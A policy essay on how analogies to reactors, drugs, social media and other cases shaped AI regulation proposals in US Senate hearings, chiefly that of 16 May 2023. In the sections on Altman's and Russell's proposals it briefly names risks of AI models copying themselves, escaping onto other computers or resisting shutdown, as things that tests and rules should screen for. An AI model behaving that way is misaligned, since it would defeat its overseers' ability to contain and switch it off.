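# How Analogies in Legislative Hearings on AI Shaped the Policies Proposed

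## How an analogy enters a hearing and becomes a proposal

In hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), lawmakers and witnesses have often explained the technology by comparing it to something older, such as nuclear reactors, new medicines, pandemics, climate change or social media. Many of these comparisons imply a policy. If an AI model is like a reactor, perhaps nobody should build one without a licence. If it is like a drug, perhaps the maker should have to prove it safe before selling it. An analogy used this way is an argument that governments should treat AI much as they treat some older thing, because the two are alike in certain respects.

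Analogies about AI have been common in the US Congress since 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. They also appear throughout debates in California, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and the United Nations. Whether these analogies change anyone's mind is a question for research. It is easier to trace who gets to present one to a committee and what must happen before it becomes a rule.

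### What a hearing is

A hearing is a meeting at which a legislative committee gathers information, mostly by questioning witnesses. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, distinguishes four kinds in the US Congress in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings collect information on a subject the committee may later write a bill about. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees.

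The boundaries between types of hearing are loose. For example, the Senate subcommittee that deals with privacy and technology called its July 2023 hearing on AI "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists three witnesses: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. None came from the executive branch, and "Principles for Regulation" describes the work of a legislative hearing rather than an oversight one.

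The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, largely decides the subjects of its hearings, which can take place before a bill exists. Witnesses can testify only if invited, and committee staff often interview them before inviting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they can invite only people who share one view. In most Senate committees, minority-party members can call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom invoke this rule formally because the two parties' staff usually agree on the witness list. The House has a similar rule, but the majority controls when those witnesses testify, on what subject and for how long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Committees can also subpoena people who refuse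 to appear, which happens mostly in investigations. They may also invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

Committees choose the witnesses who make the comparisons, and that choice probably affects which comparisons they hear. A former drug regulator, for example, will probably talk about drugs. The mix of witnesses has also changed since 2017. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted 18 witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while the share of academics fell from 26% to 15% and that of government officials from 35% to 10%. A mixed category that includes charities and advocacy groups grew to 38%. The figures don't cover which analogies the witnesses used, so they don't show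 whether companies picked ones that suited them.

A witness's views can reach the committee in three forms. Witnesses usually submit written testimony one to three days before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, they give a shortened oral version and then take questions, which committee staff have often drafted and which some committees limit to five minutes per senator. Senators may send further questions in writing afterwards, and the replies are called answers for the record. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) adds that the printed record may also include letters from people who never appeared. A witness has room in a written statement to explain where an analogy stops holding, but very little room in the oral summary, which is the part that goes out on video.

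Legislative hearings create few binding obligations. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at them. A committee does not have to base a bill on what it heard, or write a bill at all. A chief executive who tells senators that the industry would welcome a licensing agency is not legally bound to support a bill that would create one.

Hearings can still produce concrete recommendations. In October 1955 a subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings on automation, at which witnesses marvelled at computers that could process insurance claims. The hearings led to a report with 11 recommendations, on matters such as retraining and the collection of labour statistics, according to Frazier's *Lessons From 1955* (2025). The modern equivalents came partly from outside the committee system. In 2023 and 2024 a bipartisan group of senators held nine closed-topic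 forums on AI and then published a roadmap, and a 24-member House task force produced 89 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### From a remark to a law

A remark at a hearing has no procedural standing, so someone has to write it down as a proposal. The first written version is often a framework, which is a set of principles or a draft text that lawmakers circulate to see who will support it. A framework has no legal force and no place in the formal process. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws (displace them with federal law) for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of frameworks on Capitol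 Hill and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The formal path starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

1. The chamber refers the bill to a committee with authority over its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair picks which ones get attention.
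2. The committee may hold a hearing on it, though a bill can advance without one.
3. At a markup, members propose and vote on changes to the text, and then vote on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. A subcommittee cannot take that last step, so the subcommittee that heard Russell, Bengio and Amodei had no power to send a bill to the Senate floor.
4. The chamber debates the bill and votes. In the House, majority leaders mostly decide which bills get this far. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes.
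5. The other chamber passes the same text.
6. The president signs it, or vetoes it, in which case two thirds of each chamber must vote to override.

A bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapses. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since 2017, but by the Congressional Research Service's count, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence acts, and none gave an agency broad power to regulate AI. Stanford HAI, using a different method, counted 25 federal AI laws between 2016 and 2025.

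Exact counts of AI bills may be unreliable. *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* (Jackson 2025) cites a tally of 22 AI bills introduced in Congress by mid-June 2025, but notes that it omits the Take It Down Act, which became law that May. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, so most readers would have expected the tally to include it. Counting is difficult partly because more than two dozen committees have jurisdiction over AI, and at least eight of them held hearings on it in the first half of 2025.

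More AI bills advanced in 2026, but they did not get much further than earlier ones. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits of advanced AI developers. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

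Proposals can also become policy outside Congress. A president can act by executive order, which is quicker to issue than a statute but easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included reporting requirements for advanced models, and President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. State legislatures have been much more active than Congress. Stanford HAI counted 150 AI-related state laws in 2025 alone, 20 of them in California. An idea that a witness first put to senators may become law elsewhere, and a search of federal statutes alone would miss it.

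### The parts of an analogy

Every analogy of this kind starts from a source case, the older thing the speaker compares AI to. The speaker points to features the two share and infers from them that a rule that worked for the source case will work for AI.

Suppose a witness tells a committee, "We don't let children on a roller coaster until an inspector has checked it. Why do we let them talk to a chatbot nobody has checked?" The source case is the roller coaster, and it does share features with the chatbot. A company offers each to the public, each can hurt a child, and neither the child nor the parent can assess its inner workings. The inference is that an inspector should approve each chatbot before the company releases it.

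The main problem is that the witness didn't establish why inspection worked for roller coasters. The features that made it work may not be the ones the witness named. A ride stays the same between inspections, and it fails in a handful of known ways that an inspector can measure, such as a cracked weld or a worn restraint. A company can change a chatbot overnight, however, and the harm may depend on what a particular child says forty minutes into a conversation. The parent's ignorance is a good reason to want some protection, but it doesn't show that an annual visit with a checklist will provide it.

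Speakers also use comparisons to convey how serious a danger is, without a particular rule in mind. Someone who says AI could be as deadly as a pandemic is describing how large the harm could be, and could consistently favour almost any policy. A committee misunderstands this if it takes the comparison as an argument for governing AI through the kind of institutions that deal with pandemics.

Frazier's essay on the 1955 hearings is a real and fairly careful example of such an analogy. Frazier compares AI to factory and office automation because both disrupt work, and concludes that the old recommendations on growth and retraining suit AI too. Frazier concedes that those recommendations do not directly address disinformation or algorithmic bias, which is the kind of limit a witness should ideally state.

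### The designs on offer

Speakers borrow a few recurring kinds of institution from the cases they compare to AI. These institutions differ in when they take effect and in how much someone has to know for them to work.

**Licensing** means that a developer may not build or release a system without a permit, which an agency can withdraw. It applies before any harm occurs and for as long as the developer operates. For licensing to work, the agency must be able to find everyone who builds or releases systems, including those without a permit. It must also know enough about safe conduct to write permit conditions and detect when a permit holder stops meeting them.

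Pre-market approval is similar to licensing, and speakers often conflate the two, but approval applies to a product. The maker must show that each product is safe, and often that it is effective, before selling it. This requires a test that predicts what will happen in ordinary use, and a product that changes little after passing it. A regulator without such a test can still demand paperwork, but will learn little from it.

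**Liability**, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, works mostly after the event, through lawsuits. It appeals because no official has to foresee how a product will fail. A court instead has to establish what happened, who caused it and what the damage is worth. The prospect of paying may also make a company careful beforehand, if it expects victims to be able to prove their case and has enough money to lose. Neither condition is safe to assume for a catastrophe. The effect of liability also depends heavily on who may sue. A private right of action lets harmed individuals go to court without waiting for a government agency.

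A treaty with inspection is an agreement among states to limit something, with a right to check that the limit is kept. Like a licence, it is meant to prevent harm, but the parties are governments that may not trust one another. Inspectors therefore need something they can count or detect, a reliable account of how much of it each state had at the start, and access to the places where more might be. In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, a larger share than an ordinary bill needs.

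A scientific panel brings together experts to assess the evidence, usually for many governments at once, so that negotiators can argue over policy without first arguing over facts. It does this before any rules are made, and does not prohibit anything itself. It needs published research or access to private data, and a subject that changes slowly enough for its report to still be useful when it comes out.

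Bills often mix these designs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of certain large models test them before release and would have let the state's attorney general sue over specified critical harms. An analogy may support one of these provisions without being relevant to the other.

### When an analogy misleads

An analogy misleads when the proposal based on it relies on a feature that the source case, such as a nuclear reactor or a drug, has and AI lacks, or when the proposal copies a mistaken picture of the source case. Every analogy is imperfect, so a list of differences between AI and the source case is nearly useless unless it shows which ones affect the proposal.

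The objection to the roller-coaster analogy is that annual inspection relies on a machine that stays the same between inspections, while a chatbot can change. A chatbot's lack of bolts is not an objection by itself. The other kind of error would arise if rides had become safe because insurers refused to cover dangerous ones, and state inspectors had arrived later and changed little. The committee would then be copying an institution that had not been what made roller coasters safe.

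The test needs some care because earlier laws created some of the features that make a rule work. Inspectors may be able to find every roller coaster only because owners have to register them. If AI lacks such a feature, a legislature can try to create it, and the analogy then supports two rules instead of one. Other features, such as whether a dangerous thing can be copied in seconds, are much harder to change by law. AI also changes, so a comparison that was fair in 2023 may be unfair by 2026, or the reverse.

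Whether a bill passes is poor evidence of whether the analogy behind it is sound. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of action that September to the difficulty of reaching consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also found that lawmakers agreed little on what to do. A licensing bill could fail for those reasons even if the comparison with reactors were exact, and a provision based on a bad analogy could become law as part of a defence act.

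## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Senators and witnesses made most of the comparisons in this debate at a single hearing, which lasted just under three hours. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held it on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Thirteen senators questioned three witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

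The hearing has two transcripts: a rush version that Hendrix (2023) published the same day in *Transcript*, and the official record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in 2024. They mostly agree, but in the rush version Blumenthal asks for "accountability, reliability", while the official wording is "accountability or liability". This error matters because liability was one of the main policies proposed. The rush version also changes Marcus's criticism of OpenAI, "Missions drift", to "Emissions drift".

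The table lists the main comparisons roughly in the order people made them. It also includes Altman's licensing proposal, which at first came without a comparison.

| Speaker | Source case | Design proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Social media | Testing, disclosure, limits on use, liability |
| Hawley | The printing press or the atom bomb | None |
| Altman | None | Licensing and testing of models above a capability threshold |
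| Marcus | Clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A safety review before wide release |
| Marcus | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | A neutral global body for AI safety |
| Blumenthal | Nutrition labels on food | Scorecards from independent testing labs |
| Durbin | Social media | Early rules, including liability standards |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International standards, with the US leading |
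| Blackburn | Napster, radio and streaming | Payment to artists, perhaps through a third party |
| Graham | Nuclear power plants | A licence that an agency can take away |
| Coons | Social media | Earlier regulation, of no particular kind |
| Coons | The UN's climate science panel | A shared scientific baseline |
| Booker | Cars | A specialised agency as well as existing ones |
| Welch | Railroads and Wall Street | An independent commission |
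| Welch | Nuclear reactors | A licence, with independent testing |

### Social media as a warning

Speakers compared AI to social media more often than to anything else, mostly to say that Congress had acted too late. Blumenthal opened with a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading text that ChatGPT had written, then said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media". Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, gave the fullest account of that failure. He said that Congress had used Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, to give a new industry breathing space and see what would happen. The results, he said, included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, thought that being late again would do far more harm, because the effects of generative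 AI would exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitude".

This argument gives Congress a reason to act early but doesn't help it choose a rule, and the senators paired it with quite different proposals. Blumenthal wanted testing, disclosure and liability, Durbin wanted liability standards from the start, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wanted a new commission to cover both social media and AI. A researcher quoted in CNAS (2023), a think tank's response the next day, drew the same lesson from social media and then turned directly to Altman's support for licensing.

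Some senators made narrower comparisons, which were more useful because they concerned particular defects. Alex Padilla of California pointed out that social media companies had invested too little in moderating content in languages other than English, and asked what OpenAI and IBM were doing about those languages. Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned Altman about products that maximise the time children spend on them. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cited Napster, the file-sharing service that had cost musicians a great deal of money. She asked whether Altman would support something like SoundExchange, a third-party body that she said had worked for radio, but he had not heard of it.

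Altman objected to the comparison with social media. When Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about election misinformation, he replied that "this is not social media" and that it needed a different response. A person using ChatGPT is alone with a tool, he said, and can check or change what it produces before anyone else sees it. He acknowledged that the text may still spread on social media, but said OpenAI can detect someone generating large numbers of suspicious posts. He told Ossoff that OpenAI also differed commercially, because it did not sell advertising and was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never."

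The distinction also helps the case for liability. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, explained Section 230 by comparing a website to a billboard company, which is not liable for a slander that someone else pays to display. Marcus replied that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. A chatbot that makes up an accusation looks more like the person who wrote the slander than like the billboard company, so a company that says its product is not social media has a weaker claim to the legal protection social media gets. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. Marcus later cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the law applied. Hawley said that Congress could easily settle the matter, and he and Blumenthal soon wrote a bill to do so.

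### From a reactor to a licence

Hawley was the first to mention nuclear technology. He asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said he didn't know, and that the answer depended on what Americans did next. Neither comparison implies a particular rule. Altman took up the first one and said that OpenAI hoped for "a printing press moment".

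About an hour later, Graham moved in a few steps from Hawley's bomb analogy to a proposal to license AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he began with a mother whose child had killed herself after online bullying and who could not sue the company. He then listed three ways to protect consumers from any product (statutes, courts and agencies) and returned to the bomb. Graham said nuclear weapons had put a cloud over humanity, but nuclear power might help with climate change. He added that "you just can't go build a nuclear power plant", because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how people build one and requires a licence. He asked whether Altman agreed that AI tools should have licences too. "Yes," Altman said. "We've been calling for this."

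Graham next asked for an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he said should be easy to create. Altman and Marcus agreed, but Montgomery did not. No one said what the commission checks before it licenses a reactor, or what an AI regulator would check instead.

Graham's last comparison, to ladders, supports his conclusion poorly. He said that a buyer can sue the maker if a ladder breaks, and that there are standards for making ladders. Both points are sensible, but neither is a form of licensing. Graham nonetheless moved from ladders to an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away", and argued that companies would behave better if the government could put them out of business. That argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on the comparisons to reactors or ladders.

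Altman was right that OpenAI had already been calling for this, since he proposed licensing in his opening statement, well before Graham spoke. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), recommends "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability, as well as international oversight, but doesn't mention reactors or the IAEA. Its historical comparisons come from the economist Lawrence Summers, who likened ChatGPT's possible impact to that of the printing press, electricity, the wheel and fire. On this evidence, Graham supplied an analogy for a policy Altman had already proposed. The analogy may still have helped persuade Graham, who had said at the start of his remarks that he was trying to learn from the mistakes of social media.

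Welch repeated the comparison near the end. "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license," he said, and he argued that AI systems should also require a license and independent testing. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy." Marcus added that regulators should look at systems before and after release.

Taken literally, Welch's rule goes much further than Altman's. Welch spoke of AI systems in general, while Altman wanted to license only the most capable ones and to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. When Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing that goes into a model. The threshold could go up or down, for example down if algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, even though that is harder. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability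 to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create "novel biological agents".

Altman gave most of the remaining detail in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked the witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create a licensing agency, write safety tests that a model must pass before release, and require audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. As Altman explained them, none of these proposals came from nuclear regulation. By September, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed their own framework, which Microsoft's president discussed in written testimony (Smith 2023, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*).

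### Drugs, physics and the climate

Marcus's comparison with medicines was more developed than Graham's with reactors. In his opening statement, he asked for independent scientists to examine AI systems before they were widely released, in something like a clinical trial. He told Kennedy that he wanted "a safety review like we use with the FDA", because when a company introduces something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy said he wasn't sure he agreed but that it was a good answer. Marcus told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that a company should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use, and show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outsiders would then judge the company's case.

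A month later, Marcus (2023) gave the senators more detail about the scheme in written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*. He proposed simple registration for small research releases and much heavier scrutiny for large ones, with examiners who could demand more data and further safeguards. He also suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for discussion. He drew most specifically on the way drug testing gradually increases in scale. He told the hearing that a company might reasonably release a system to a million or ten million people, but not to 100 million, so that it could find problems while they were still small.

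Marcus described the process as a way "to get that license", which conflates approval with licensing. He also raised a problem for his own analogy, apparently without meaning to. Blumenthal had asked about nutrition labels for AI, an idea everyone liked, and IBM already published factsheets that it compared to such labels. Marcus supported the labels but explained that researchers cannot properly measure a model's accuracy if its training data contains the test questions, so they need to know what went into the model before they can judge how it will handle anything new. An FDA-style review also depends on predictive tests, so it would have the same problem.

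His other model was CERN. He wanted a similar institution, "global, international, and neutral", that would work on AI safety instead of high-energy physics. Within about an hour, this proposal for shared research had become part of a conversation about controlling weapons. Durbin called CERN "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose" and wondered aloud whether that was fair. CERN is a laboratory and does not arbitrate anything, but Marcus did not correct him. Coons later spoke of "CERN and nuclear energy" as a single model and said he was concerned about proliferation.

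Durbin made one of the few real tests of an analogy that morning. He set aside the CERN and nuclear examples because government had been involved in them "from day one", whereas AI was an innovation without an obvious boundary. He said an American agency could govern American companies, but not what would "bombard us from outside". Altman cited the IAEA, the international body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He said something similar might work for AI because few companies could get enough of the specialised chips, the chip supply chain offered a point of control, and the United States had power over the firms involved. The case for an international body depends far more on these claims about AI in 2023 than on the IAEA's existence.

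Graham then asked about China. He thought no world organisation would work without it. Altman softened his position slightly, saying a world organisation was not necessary as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect.

Coons offered a gentler model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research. He said it had given countries a common understanding of what was happening, even where they disagreed about what to do. He asked Marcus which organisation could convene a similar discussion on AI. Marcus mentioned the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but admitted that global politics was not his specialty. The discussion ended there, and nobody asked whether such a panel could keep up with AI.

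Nobody in the official record compares AI to a pandemic. Altman came closest when he spoke of biological agents that a person might make with AI's help. Kennedy imagined a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might use the technology to kill everyone, but he did not mention disease. Blumenthal's only comparison from biology was to the Human Genome Project, which he cited as an example of international cooperation.

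### Cars, railroads and the case for an agency

Booker and Welch argued from the history of American regulation. Booker said the car had solved New York City's horse manure crisis but had also brought road deaths and pollution. He said several federal agencies now deal with cars, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Welch recalled that Congress had set up commissions when railroads were "running rampant over the interest of farmers" and when Wall Street had no rules. He argued that Congress can't keep up with technology and should give the job to a body that can. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House the year before and planned to reintroduce it. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

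Montgomery had told Graham that she didn't think there should be a new agency. Booker raised the question again, using cars as an analogy, and asked whether she could imagine a need for something specific and nimble in addition to the existing regulators. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should design it, she said yes, but to a slightly different idea, that Congress should have the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology.

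A week later, Montgomery argued the opposite of Booker's case from much the same examples. In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill, she writes that the highway safety agency should regulate AI in self-driving cars because it already knows about cars, and that a new AI agency would know nothing about railroads. She wants Congress to make "every agency an AI agency", with a central group of experts to advise them. Booker's list gives her some support, because although cars have agencies of their own, the Environmental Protection Agency deals with pollution from many sources, including cars. The history of the car shows that several regulators can end up overseeing a transformative technology, but it doesn't show whether AI needs a new one.

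### Resistance in the room

Montgomery mainly argued that government should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. She wanted lighter rules for a chatbot that recommends restaurants than for a system that helps decide who gets a loan. She offered a counter-analogy only in her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023). People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, she writes, and the rules for desks and aeroplanes depend mainly on their use, not on the wrench. At the hearing she said only that AI is "just a tool". Graham also used the word "tool" in his exchange with Altman, just before he brought up ladders, but he took it to support a licence.

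Hirono identified the problem with regulating AI by use. She said the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud, and asked how anyone would separate the two. The wrench analogy helps to show why this is hard. A regulator can find the company that builds the aeroplane and inspect the aeroplane, but a chatbot's user may decide what to use it for a moment before typing. Montgomery's approach works better where an identifiable business, such as a bank, uses AI for a known purpose.

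Hirono was also skeptical of licensing. She could not "envision or imagine right now" a scheme that would cover so vast a technology, and when Altman suggested labelling AI-generated images, she pointed out that labels don't need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said licensing was for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work, rather than for what models could do at that time. Hirono accepted this. Altman's answer was still a large concession, since much of the morning had been about elections, copyright and children, which the licence would mostly not address.

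Welch asked what could go wrong with an AI agency. Altman worried that it might slow American companies while China moved ahead, or impose requirements on small firms that only a company like OpenAI could handle. He still wanted an agency, although Fortune (2025) described his testimony two years later as "worlds away" from this position. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. He described a government that appears to act but changes little, while the paperwork keeps small competitors out. Hawley thought capture had been the usual outcome for a hundred years.

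Blumenthal questioned whether an agency would be competent. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, and said that Congress could create ten agencies but that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He added, "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures." His examples included the FDA and the IAEA, which Marcus and Altman had offered as models. If he was right, AI's resemblance to a drug or a reactor would be little reason to expect a similar agency to regulate it well. However, Blumenthal didn't say which failures he had in mind, and he remained open to an agency.

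Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Marcus had signed it but said he was more concerned about mass release than research. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal warned that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead", and Booker said nobody would pause.

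Hawley then proposed that Congress create a broad federal private right of action for harm from generative AI, and allow class actions too. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue OpenAI already. Marcus said the plan would make many lawyers rich and would be too slow, since a case can take a decade. When Hawley asked whether he thought it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it would. His better objection was that existing law has gaps. Courts know how to handle one false statement about one person, he said, but it is less clear what they would do about billions of pieces of misinformation from a foreign government. Hawley answered that the mere threat of a lawsuit is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

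Blumenthal suggested to Montgomery that her support for a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, fitted Hawley's idea. "Yes, that's exactly right," she said. As he closed the hearing, Blumenthal recalled industries that had told senators they favoured rules, "but not those rules", and said he sensed something more genuine this time. Montgomery's written answers of 5 June differ from her testimony. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) opposes a new liability framework for AI, asks Congress to preempt state laws on the subject, and wants the rules enforced through expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action".

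## Nuclear reactors and the licensing of AI developers

To get the kind of licence that Graham and Welch cited, a reactor company mostly has to predict how its plant could fail. AI developers can't yet make such predictions about their models, so holding them to the same standard would be more demanding than it sounded in May 2023.

### How a reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers two main routes to a reactor licence. A company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or it can apply for one licence that covers both construction and operation and refer to a standard design that the commission has already certified. Commission staff review the site's earthquake and flood risks, weather and nearby population. They also review the applicant's safety analysis of the design, which can run to thousands of pages. A committee of outside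 experts gives its own opinion, and people the plant would affect can request a hearing.

Much of the safety analysis covers a list of possible accidents. For example, the applicant assumes that a large cooling pipe breaks and a safety component fails at the same time, then calculates how hot the fuel becomes. For the most common type of reactor, NRC rules have long required the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers can calculate these temperatures because they know how the metal, water and uranium behave, and have checked much of this knowledge by experiment.

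A second analysis estimates how likely each accident is. Engineers list the events that could start one, trace each event through the safety systems and multiply the probabilities. Suppose that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it (both numbers are invented). This sequence would then damage the core about once in 100,000 years:

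1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives the core damage frequency. The method is unreliable if analysts miss a single cause that can disable several safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. The United States has about 94 reactors, so if all of them only just met the benchmark, the country could expect roughly one damaged core a century. The benchmark supports broader goals from 1986, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. These are goals, not licence conditions, and they leave out sabotage, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns deliberate misuse.

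The commission continues to oversee a reactor after licensing it. It stations inspectors at each plant and licenses the individual operators, and significant changes require its approval. It can also order a shutdown when there has been no accident. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

### Russell's version of the analogy

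The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more careful comparison with reactors on 25 July 2023, before the same Senate subcommittee. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, argues that regulators require providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches to show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling or deploying them. He would keep this requirement even if providers could not meet it, writing, "If that's not possible, so be it."

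Russell then explains where AI falls short of nuclear reactors. Nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival, and AI developers have no accepted safe template like the standard reactor designs. Developers can improve a model's behaviour after its initial training, for example by having people rate its answers, but he writes that these methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

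For most of AI's history, he writes, researchers built systems from components they understood, much as nuclear engineers do, and could usually predict whether a change would help. Modern models instead come from an automatic process that makes quintillions of small adjustments to billions of numbers, and their inner workings are largely impossible to understand.

Russell still wanted the government to license AI providers and register their systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be onerous, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year even though each needs about ten permits. In place of the missing safety criterion, he proposed a list of behaviours forbidden to AI systems, including copying themselves, breaking into other computers and helping to make biological weapons. Providers would have to withdraw any system that did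 any of these things from the market, and every provider would need a proven way to switch off its system and all copies. He called these rules necessary but not sufficient for safety.

According to the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Russell said he believed that reactor designers originally had to show no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, then one in a million years, and now one in 10 million. The first figure matches the NRC's benchmark, which has not tightened in this way. The later figures are nearer to what manufacturers calculate for their newer designs. Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 reactor is about one in two million per year. This correction does not undermine Russell's main point, because he attributed the progress to a scientific understanding of materials and designs, of a kind that AI researchers have barely begun to develop.

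The other two witnesses also supported strong controls. Yoshua Bengio asked for licences for people and organisations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, and compared the models to cars and aeroplanes. He warned that without a way to measure the risk, any regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He also expected regulators to pass a dangerous model as safe at least once, so he agreed with Russell that they needed the power to recall models.

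### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). The one-page text from Blumenthal's office has five elements. It doesn't name any analogies as the source of these elements, but several possible ones came up in the hearings.

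| Element | Main provisions | Closest source case |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent oversight body | Registration, risk management, testing before release, incident reports, audits | Reactors and aircraft |
| Legal accountability | Enforcement by the oversight body, private rights of action, no Section 230 protection | Social media, as a warning |
| National security | Export controls and sanctions covering models and hardware | Weapons and other sensitive technology |
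| Transparency | Disclosure of training data and limitations, watermarks, a public database of incidents | Food labels and aviation accident reports |
| Protection of consumers and children | Notice of AI decisions, a right to human review, strict limits on generative AI involving children | Social media |

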